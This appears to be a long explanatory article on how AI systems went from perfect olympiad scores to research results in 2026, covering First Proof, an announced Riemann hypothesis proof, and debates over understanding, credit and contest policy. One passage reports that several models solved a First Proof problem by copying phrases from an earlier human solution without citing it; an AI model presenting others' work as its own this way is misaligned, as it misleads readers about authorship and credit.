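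### What a perfect score still measures

Most of these worries apply less to the perfect scores of 2026. The problems were new and required full proofs, and official markers judged some of the entries. Claude Opus 5 wrote 24 solutions that all passed, so at least one model could succeed repeatedly. A score of 42 shows that, within hours, a system can write complete proofs for six unfamiliar problems that need only school-level theory but a lot of ingenuity.

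It is less clear how hard those six problems were. The seven perfect human scores are weak evidence that no problem deserved Chen's "brutal" rating, but the third was still hard. According to the IMO's score tables, only two of the six members of the US team, which came second, solved it completely.

When several systems get a perfect 42, their scores don't show which is better. The AIME and HMMT reached this point first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 97% on both in 2026. Dekoninck and colleagues tried to keep contests useful by collecting twelve problems from 2025 that four leading models had failed on every attempt, but the best score on that set reached 80% within about a year. They have now retired all of their competition benchmarks in favour of tests built from recent research papers.

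A model that scores near the maximum on one contest can also have weaknesses that the contest didn't test. Math Kangaroo is a multiple-choice contest, mainly for middle-school and early high-school pupils, and many of its questions depend on a picture. It is far easier for people than the AIME, yet GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower on it (95%), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 72%. The models often made mistakes when a question required reasoning about the image itself rather than about a description of it in words.

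Equally correct proofs can also differ in how useful they are to a reader. The USAMO judges consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, while some open models skipped important details or wrote long paragraphs that made the argument hard to find. The IMO's seven-point scale has no marks for clarity. Contest scores are still informative about small models and new training methods, which have room to improve. Dekoninck and colleagues now see evaluating these as the main use of the AIME and HMMT.

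## Did AI systems that mastered competitions go on to do research?

In July 2025, after AI systems from two companies had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics, was now clearly on the horizon. "Obviously not," he answered. He noted that IMO contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He suspected that the same obstacles kept AI out of research and many other jobs, such as difficulty handling a lot of material at once, planning far ahead and staying consistent, as well as unclear rewards and a lack of training data. But he allowed that some of these obstacles might disappear soon or might already have gone.

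Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. So AI did go from competitions to research, though how much its competition ability contributed to its research ability is less clear.

### Open problems the size of contest problems

By January 2026 AI systems had solved a few open problems. Litt told Epoch AI that these were about as hard as an easy or medium IMO problem, which a strong student might solve in a couple of hours. Some had probably stayed open only because so few people work on any one question. For example, the 1996 paper that posed Erdős Problem 124 had just 14 citations. AI had solved an easier version of that problem but not the hard version.

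Litt saw few signs of deeper ability. Whenever he thought about an open problem, he first asked models for ideas, which were almost always nonsense. The models made real attempts in combinatorics, but in algebraic geometry they mostly searched the literature for the statement and added a step or two of reasoning. He gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 15% chance of being solved within ten years. He also predicted that AI would not solve any of the Millennium Prize problems on its own in that time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

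In March 2025, Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Litt gave odds of three to one. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his statement from February 2026 that he now expected to lose.

### First Proof

That same month a group of mathematicians ran the first round of First Proof, a challenge that gave entrants a week to answer ten research questions unlikely to be in any model's training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI systems solved more than half of the questions, with varying amounts of human help. The organisers did not officially mark the answers and could not check how much people had contributed, so the result was encouraging but not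 conclusive.

The second round, in June, was much stricter. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that ten researchers each supplied a question they had answered in their own work but not yet published. The First Proof team ran the AI systems itself and gave them no human help, and thirty mathematicians vetted the answers. Only publicly available models could enter, which ruled out Aletheia, a Google system built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

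A system from ETH Zurich did best. It used ChatGPT, which could consult a "council" that included Claude and Google's Gemini when it got stuck. Castelvecchi gives its score as six out of ten, but Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives six or seven, because some proofs were borderline. The graders accepted proofs that a journal would return with only minor revisions. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, without a council, solved four or five. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, which built its own scaffold around ChatGPT, placed between the two. A Princeton system that relied mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro came last.

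Some of the successes came from working through long, tedious arguments, as models had done in olympiad geometry. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, said that in one case the AI carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Several models solved Problem 2 by adapting an earlier human solution to a similar problem, reusing its notation and copying some phrases line by line without citing it.

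Three of the ten problems were not solved by any entrant. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team found that on some of these the systems missed an unexpected idea that the human proof uses to close the last gap. On others they had the right plan but could not get all the details to work. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, doubted that the unsolved problems were harder than the rest, but thought they tended to be further from anything in the literature. Human contestants have similar difficulty with olympiad problems like the windmill.

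### Settling a question with an example

By the time of the second round, a language model had already solved its first fairly famous open problem. In May OpenAI announced that a model had answered a question Erdős posed 80 years earlier. Given n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? If the points form a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four others one unit away, which gives about 2n pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each has twelve, four along the grid lines and eight more because 3² + 4² = 5², which gives about 6n pairs.

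Larger grids with better-chosen spacings raise the number of pairs per point without limit, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. The beginning of this problem would suit an olympiad, but the counterexample comes from algebraic number theory, which few specialists in this kind of geometry know. The model's wide knowledge therefore probably helped as much as its ingenuity.

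In July Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps made of polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it.

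Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem, and that Claude worked on it during the football World Cup final. Several independent mathematicians then verified the result. A counterexample of this kind is easy to check once found, because it is a list of polynomials. Mathematicians only need to confirm that the determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place.

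Contests often ask for examples too, such as the function that reaches the bound in Problem 3 of the 2025 IMO. But by then the contestant has proved the bound and knows roughly what the function must look like. Nobody who worked on the Jacobian conjecture knew whether a counterexample existed.

Around the start of August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. OpenAI said in its announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, that no one had made progress on the main question in any of the ten problems for at least a decade, and that each solution cost less than $2,000. It also released Lean versions of the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the results, including the one on Ramsey numbers with many topics.

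Another of the ten is Ehrhart's volume conjecture. In the plane, the conjecture is that a convex shape has an area of at most 4.5 if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), whose centre of mass is (0, 0), reaches this limit. Ehrhart proved the plane case himself, and it would make a fair but hard contest problem. OpenAI's model proved the corresponding bound, (n + 1)ⁿ/n!, in every dimension n, which meant proving a general statement rather than finding one example.

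### A disputed Millennium problem

In September, eight months after Litt's prediction about the Millennium problems, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Scientific American reports that the model proved it can, and that OpenAI certified the proof in Lean. As with the Jacobian conjecture, a single example settles the question. Proving that an example works is much harder here, though, because a computer simulation can show a flow getting faster but can't prove that its speed becomes infinite.

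People disagree about how much the model owed to others. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge were working on a rival proof with help from several AI models. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method the two were using on a related problem, and OpenAI denied this. If the allegation is true, the model still found a proof, but people supplied some of the judgment about which approach was promising. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result on 20 November, the day of the Riemann proof.

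### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is built from the whole numbers, and its values are complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where it equals zero lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle of the strip, where the real part is 1/2.

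In August, Anthropic reported that an earlier, unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a related result. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and the model raised that bound to 67.2%. It explored 650 unsuccessful ideas before coordinating about 60 subagents (copies of the model that work on separate parts of a task), according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Alpöge and a colleague checked the paper, and Claude wrote a version in Lean.

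Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* opened with the claim that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. That judgment was reasonable at the time but out of date within three months.

In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edges of the critical strip. The proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. According to Kai Williams, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

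The proof uses a sum over powers of primes. Every power of a prime p has weight log p, so 2, 4 and 8 all have weight log 2, and every other number has weight 0. For a large number y, the sum adds up the weight of each n up to y multiplied by (y/n − 1). A simple formula approximates this sum. When y is ten million, both are about 145 million, and the Riemann hypothesis would keep them within about 150 of each other. A zero off the critical line would make the difference swing far more widely as y grows.

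*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. For sums of this kind, the difference from the formula never rises much above the square root of y anywhere in certain long ranges. These ranges run from Y to Y^1.5, and Y can be as large as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the difference above that limit somewhere in such a range, so there are no zeros to the right.
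3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

The third step is simple enough for a contest, and the second uses fairly standard analysis. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, subjects that people study in graduate school, if at all.

But the idea behind the first step is simple to describe. Litt had said in January that mathematicians knew roughly what a proof should look like, because André Weil had proved an analogous statement about curves decades earlier. However, parts of Weil's argument made no sense for whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov later found another proof of the analogous statement, which starts from a fact that every contestant knows. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, even if repeated roots are counted as often as they repeat. So if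 it has a root repeated m times at each of N points, N is at most d/m. One can therefore show that there are few points by building a polynomial whose roots at those points repeat many times.

This argument relies on derivatives, which show whether a root repeats, but whole numbers have no derivatives. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says the new proof descends from Stepanov's. Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. For a sum up to X, Claude then suggested a chain of about √X theta lifts, each playing the role of one repetition of a root. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The work built on a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and lasted from that day to 16 November.

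The main idea is to imitate a simple counting argument where it doesn't seem to apply. An olympiad solver would recognise that kind of idea. But choosing √X theta lifts requires deeper knowledge of the subject than any contest does, and the solver has to believe for weeks that the analogy will work.

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. Other mathematicians checked it within a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes compiling every file, confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and running a second, independently written proof checker. These checks found no errors. The Lean statement was also unlikely to misstate the hypothesis, because it is short and Lean's main library already contained a standard version of it.

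On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that passed the same kinds of check. It is less than half a percent of the original length, which suggests that most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary.

It will take much longer for people to understand the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it is still a working draft and relies on thirteen statements from the Lean proof or elsewhere that it does not prove outright. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the October proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

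### Did contest training make the difference?

At least three things could explain why the systems got so much better at research. Training on contest problems may have taught them skills that carry over. The models may have improved at everything, including mathematics. Or the gain may have come from what developers built around the models, such as long runs, teams of subagents, literature search and formal checking.

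Contest training may have helped AI systems do research. Developers rewarded reasoning models for solving problems with known answers, and later for writing whole proofs. Litt thinks the real change with reasoning models was that they could reliably apply well-known techniques. Research needs that skill too. The first open problems AI solved were about the size of contest problems, which is also consistent with this explanation.

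A team that includes Thomas Hubert, the first author of the AlphaProof paper, built an agent for research mathematics that pairs a language model with Lean, much as AlphaProof did. The Brief (2026) reports that the agent solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures about number sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem. This is good evidence that a method developed for olympiads also works on some research problems.

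But contest skill was not enough for research. In January, according to Litt, almost every leading model could win gold at the 2025 IMO, yet their ideas about deep open problems were useless. In June, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved at most half of the First Proof problems, although GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USAMO. At first, the models were strongest in subjects close to contests, such as inequalities and combinatorics. By November, Claude was working with theta lifts, which olympiad problems give no practice in.

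Comparing contest scores with research scores across models doesn't settle whether one skill leads to the other, because new models tend to be better than old ones at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics index and 164 on the software engineering index in September. The scores could be close because both skills depend largely on general ability, or because developers worked hard on both.

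Claude is a more informative case because it breaks the pattern. Anthropic's models have consistently done better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest, and worse at mathematics, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Yet Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof was also an enormous piece of software. Litt said in January that AI's main weakness in research was the same as in other work, since no model could do a task that takes a person six months. He expected good mathematical research to follow once models could write software on that scale. The Claude result fits this prediction better than it fits the idea that contest skill was decisive. It is only one case, though, and Anthropic's internal models may have different strengths from those it has released.

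Knowledge is another part of general ability, and contests test it very little. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level problems with answers that a program can check, tests it a great deal. By October 2025 models had solved 57% of its problems at least once. The problem writers had rated each problem on how much background it needed, how long and fiddly the work was, and how much creativity it took. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or more work, but its results did not correlate with the creativity ratings. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern.

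Litt's explanation is that people and models solve the same problem differently. A person who gets stuck often has to guess an intermediate fact and then prove it, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model trained on the literature may already have learned the fact. Litt thinks anybody who matched the models on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models weren't at the time. So even a good score on research-level questions could be weak evidence of research ability.

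The best evidence that added machinery helps comes from First Proof, where the ETH system and OpenAI's entry used the same underlying model. The version with the council solved six or seven problems, compared with four or five for the version without it. The difference could be as small as one problem, but it is consistent with the developers' own choices. In August's work on the zeta function, for example, Claude was allowed 650 failed attempts before it succeeded.

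At the 2026 IMO, scaffolds no longer helped the strongest models much, but research questions leave more room for improvement. Even there, a scaffold can't replace a good model. Gemini with Princeton's scaffold scored lower than ChatGPT without a scaffold.

Formal checking may have mattered most for the longest proofs, because it removes two of the obstacles on Litt's list. A person or model that makes one mistake in every thousand steps can't trust a proof with a million steps, but Lean rejects mistakes as they occur. Lean also makes it clear when a proof has succeeded, even if nobody is available to read it. Anthropic's Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People had found the proof itself in the 1990s, but formalizing it required the consistency over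 long stretches that Litt had found lacking in 2025.

The evidence suggests that contest training helped the models at first by teaching them to write proofs and use standard techniques, and that most of their later progress came from general improvement and better machinery. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with contest problems and one without, and compare them on research. Outsiders can't run this test, and the companies have said little about how they trained the models that proved the famous results.

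### What the successes don't show

A list of solved problems gives little information about how many the same system failed to solve. Willison noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Litt recalled an earlier OpenAI paper that reported solving one of about ten open problems taken from conference proceedings, which at least gives a success rate. First Proof also gives a rate, but a rough one, because each round has only ten problems.

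Epoch AI announced the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026. It consists of 68 significant problems of Erdős, stated in Lean, that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from those still open in August. An AI system must prove or disprove each one within a set budget. Because the list and the budget are fixed in advance, a company can't report only its successes, and nobody can decide afterwards that a solved problem was easy.

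People also contributed problems or ideas to the famous results. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, and Alpöge supplied the starting idea for the Riemann proof. OpenAI's ten problems were conjectures or open questions that mathematicians had already stated and thought worth solving. In January Litt said that he would take AI more seriously as a researcher if it made an interesting new definition, posed a good question or developed a technique without a clear precursor. On 1 September, although the unit distance result had impressed him, he still thought that models struggled with intuition, theory building and identifying the right questions (Li and Litt, 2026, *Daniel Litt*).

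One of Litt's reasons is that mathematicians get to know a new object by playing with it for months, whereas a model's knowledge is largely fixed when its training ends. The German mathematician Peter Scholze has been developing a new kind of space called Gestalten. Litt said in January that models could look up the paper on them but couldn't really work with the objects in it. Claude's six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis show that models can now work on a problem for much longer, but most of the objects it used had been studied for decades.

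For most mathematicians, AI is still more of an assistant than an independent researcher. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some authors may not disclose their use of AI, so the true figures could be higher.

It is also too early to know whether the Riemann proof contains a new technique that other people can use. In March Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Kai Williams reported four days after the announcement that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anybody to tell. Litt suggests waiting five years and counting the results that use a proof's ideas. The 2008 proof of the Kakeya conjecture over finite fields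 passes this test easily, because it introduced a method that many mathematicians have used since. AlphaProof's long case analysis for Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO earned seven points, but Litt expects nothing to come of it.

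## Is solving problems the aim of mathematics?

A correct proof may lead to nothing further, and whether that matters depends on what mathematics is for. Mathematicians disagreed about this long before computers could prove hard theorems, and essays by Timothy Gowers and William Thurston still influence the debate.

### Problem solvers and theory builders

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Gowers asked readers whether they agreed more that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both statements. Gowers thought that theory builders, who lean toward the first, had more prestige than problem solvers, who lean toward the second. A problem-solving subject such as combinatorics can look to an outsider like a collection of unrelated puzzles.

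Gowers replied that methods, rather than big theorems, hold such a subject together. One of his examples was Erdős's coin-tossing proof of a bound on Ramsey numbers. Few mathematicians ever need the bound. The proof is famous because mathematicians learned from it that a random object will often do when they need one whose parts are spread evenly. So even someone who cares only about solving problems has a reason to care how a solution works, because the next problem may need the same idea.

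### Thurston and the field that emptied

Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, thought that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, and that theorems are one way of producing it. He opened his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* by setting aside the question of how mathematicians prove theorems and asking how they advance understanding, as Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

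Thurston illustrated this with the derivative, from school calculus. You can think of it as the slope of a curve, as the speed of a moving object at one instant, as a rule that turns x³ into 3x², or as the straight line that best fits a curve near a point. A computer checking a proof needs only one definition, but a person who knows several of these ways of thinking can solve problems that someone who knows only one cannot.

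Thurston also described what happened when he proved theorems faster than other people could understand them. In the early 1970s he worked on foliations, ways of filling a space with thin layers, like the pages of a closed book. He proved one major theorem after another, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Some told him they were advising students to stay away because he was cleaning it out.

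Thurston believed plenty of good questions remained. He partly blamed his papers, which he had written in a compressed style for readers who shared his background, so few people learned to think as he did. He also decided that he had misjudged his colleagues, giving them answers when they wanted understanding they could use themselves.

Thurston changed his approach when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He lectured, circulated his notes widely, and worked on background theory that others could use, rather than rushing to publish every proof. This time the subject grew, and other people proved many of its theorems. The two cases differ in other ways, and he was better known by the time of the second. But his theorems were correct in both, so correctness alone can't explain why people left the first field and joined the second.

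### The Fields Medallists' argument

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists applied a similar view of mathematics to AI. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, notes that they did so a week after AI had settled one of the biggest open problems. One of them, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published the full text. The other signatories include Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze and Stanislav Smirnov. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

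1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding. Solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually turned into textbook material.
3. AI can now produce solutions without that process. Companies often announce them in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.
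4. The companies treat solved problems as a benchmark, so they pursue solutions whether or not understanding follows.
5. Producing answers this way, faster and faster, could therefore harm the field that the problems came from.

This is a familiar problem with all kinds of measures. Exam results, for example, are a good guide to a school until it teaches only the exam. The medallists don't oppose AI in mathematics as such, and write that it could enhance and speed up genuine study.

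In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), Gowers says his main reason was the letter's claim about the primary goal. He sees a spectrum from mathematicians who value understanding as a means of solving problems to those who value problems as a means of understanding. He did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament was wrong. Gowers has had early access to some OpenAI models but says the company has never paid him.

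But the medallists' conclusion doesn't depend entirely on that claim. Problem solvers also need methods they can reuse, so unreadable proofs would help them little. They may have more to lose than theory builders, since a machine may solve their favourite problems first.

### When does a solution bring understanding?

People can learn a great deal from a problem they never solve. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started with cubes. The differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are 6 and 6. He found by experiment that taking differences of nth powers n times always gives the constant n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when a teacher later covered them.

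In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026), the economist Joshua Gans remembers looking for one book in a library and finding something better on the same shelf, which stopped happening when people began to search online. A student who gets a finished proof from a chatbot may miss discoveries in the same way. In the Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, says that students who can easily get one answer lose the chance to see a problem from several angles.

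People can also solve a problem without learning much about why the answer is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. Mathematicians wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true. They probably feel the same way about one of the bounds on R(5,5), which relies on a computer search.

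Solving and understanding did not always go together even before language models, and an AI solution can still lead to understanding. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding it. The combinatorialist Noga Alon called the counterexample's use of algebraic number theory "elegant and clever", but this is weaker evidence of understanding because OpenAI chose the quotation.

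The unit distance result was a single construction that experts could study immediately. The enormous first version of the Riemann proof is far more work to read. In both cases, people have to find the idea and explain it before anyone else can use it, and they need time and a reason to do so.

### Hundreds of results in a day

The worry about mass production became concrete on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model. The manuscripts covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The 372 included 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics.

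The medallists had warned of a flood of "true/false" statements. The number of results fits that description better than their content does, because only 21% were counterexamples and most of the rest were general proofs, which at least have arguments that someone could study.

OpenAI's release left a lot to study. Complete Lean certificates covered 42% of the problems, so people would have to check the proofs of more than 200 others in some other way. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original questions. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Only ten proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning.

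Thurston's experience suggests that such a release could discourage people from entering a field even when good questions remain. He was one person working in one subject, whereas this release reached most areas of mathematics at once. But people left foliations partly because they expected Thurston to finish the subject, and solving a problem sometimes opens up new ones. In Ramsey theory, for example, the 2023 result on four friends led to a general one within three years. It is too early to tell from student numbers which effect will be larger.

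### The case for the proofs

OpenAI has conceded part of the medallists' argument. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, promises better citations and exposition in future and funding for workshops on understanding AI results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising the company, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

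Three weeks later, OpenAI went further when it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture and two other major results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", to organise groups to study the results, and followed their advice on how to release each one. It published the mathematics at once so that researchers could organise their own study of it, arranged for an outside group to interpret the computer science, and held back the physics until experts had decided what to do.

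Researchers were excited by OpenAI's results but still annoyed by how it announced them, and asked why a company should pick the experts who control the process, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese news report based on interviews by The Verge. Independent funding may help. In October the Simons Foundation, which supports mathematical research, joined OpenAI and Anthropic in committing $15 million to mathematicians who evaluate AI results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

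Others think the medallists worry too much. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the standard of understanding has always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than anyone can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. Nguyen therefore sees a formally checked machine proof as one more tool. He compares it to satellite navigation, which made the skill of finding longitude unnecessary without anyone regretting it.

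The comparison works for someone who needs a theorem only as a tool, because a navigator needs a position, not an explanation of it. It works less well for people whose job is to decide which questions to ask next, since nobody has shown that they can do this well without having worked through proofs.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts that mathematics is about understanding but thinks the medallists criticise their own profession too little. Universities and journals spent decades counting papers, he argues, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them. Collas similarly writes that, long before anyone trained a model, the economics of the field led people to mistake proofs, which he calls the "residue" of the work, for its product. This seems right, and it strengthens the medallists' worry, because institutions that already reward output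 will reward AI output too.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to a different claim by the medallists, that the decisions of the people who control AI will largely determine whether mathematics benefits. *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen, 2026) points out that they gave no argument for this. Cowen expects AI to bring enormous benefits to his own field, most of which economists can't yet foresee. The medallists' claim has some support, however. In October, OpenAI moved from a mass release to a separate plan for each result in under three weeks, so at least some of the outcome depends on what companies choose to do.

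### Credit and explanation

Mathematicians had begun to write rules before the medallists' statement. About sixty people from ten countries met in Leiden in September 2025, and a smaller group spent the next eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to look for the human work behind a model's output, and to say so when they can't trace it. It adds that companies' press releases can't replace peer review.

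Alper and colleagues argue that credit belongs to people and that nobody should give it to an automated system, because credit and responsibility go together and human authors must answer for every argument and citation. Lean can now check a proof that no author has read, which weakens the part of their argument about correctness, but it can't check whether the authors have credited the right people.

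The declaration has no force over companies, and those who wrote it say that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. One of them, Harris (2026), complains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that industry publicity distorts the public's idea of what mathematics is for. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, sees "fantastic possibilities" in AI as an honest research assistant, but says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that this is only a small part of what is happening.

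The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Researchers attend the conference to learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is of little use to them. For its 2027 meeting, STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes every submission with its authors' names, and requires a video about each paper. It can enforce these rules because it decides which papers to accept.

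The video must be about 20 to 30 minutes long and show an author on screen explaining why the problem matters, how the proof works and what was difficult. Authors may use AI to write the paper or prepare the slides, as long as they disclose any substantial help with the paper, but a person has to give the talk. Under the STOC instructions, a reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

These rules test understanding more directly than a written proof does, though imperfectly. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and a nervous speaker could do badly despite knowing the subject well. The limit of five papers did not prevent a surge in submissions. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. The organisers call the policies experiments and plan to keep only what works.

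### What contests leave out

An IMO contestant doesn't have to say why a problem matters, where it came from or what else the idea behind the solution might solve. The contest belongs to the problem solvers' culture, but Gowers values that culture partly for ideas that others can reuse, and at the IMO a long calculation earns the same seven points as such an idea.

Judging work only by whether it solves the problem does little harm when the solvers are teenagers. A pupil who solves an unfamiliar problem in ninety minutes has almost certainly understood something, so the score is a fair sign of understanding. An ugly solution also does no harm to mathematics, since the setters already have a good one. Neither point holds when an AI company applies the same standard to open problems, because a model's solution may not improve anyone's understanding and there may be no better proof available.

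Alper and colleagues object that companies use specific mathematical tasks as misleading measures of how well their products reason in general. First Proof acknowledges a limit even in its own test, which uses real research questions. As Anthropic (2026) summarises this view in its February roundup, most research consists of working out what the question is, which a test that supplies the question can't measure.

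In his 1990 article *Mathematical Education*, Thurston warned against confusing contests with mathematics. He compared them to spelling bees. Good spelling has some connection with good writing, but a champion speller may have no talent as a writer, and some fine writers spell badly. He argued that confusing the two would needlessly discourage many potential writers.

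## What are competitions for, now that AI can solve the problems?

Computers have been able to check spelling for decades, but people still hold spelling bees because contestants aren't allowed to use them. Most mathematics contests work the same way, so AI's perfect scores have changed the exams little. AI has had more effect on contests that students take at home or on a computer, and on what students do between contests.

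### Cheating

The IMO is hard to cheat at with AI. Its regulations ban computers and communication devices from the examination room, and organisers will generally refuse requests to write on a computer, even from contestants with special needs. A team can sit the exam remotely only after an event such as a war or an earthquake.

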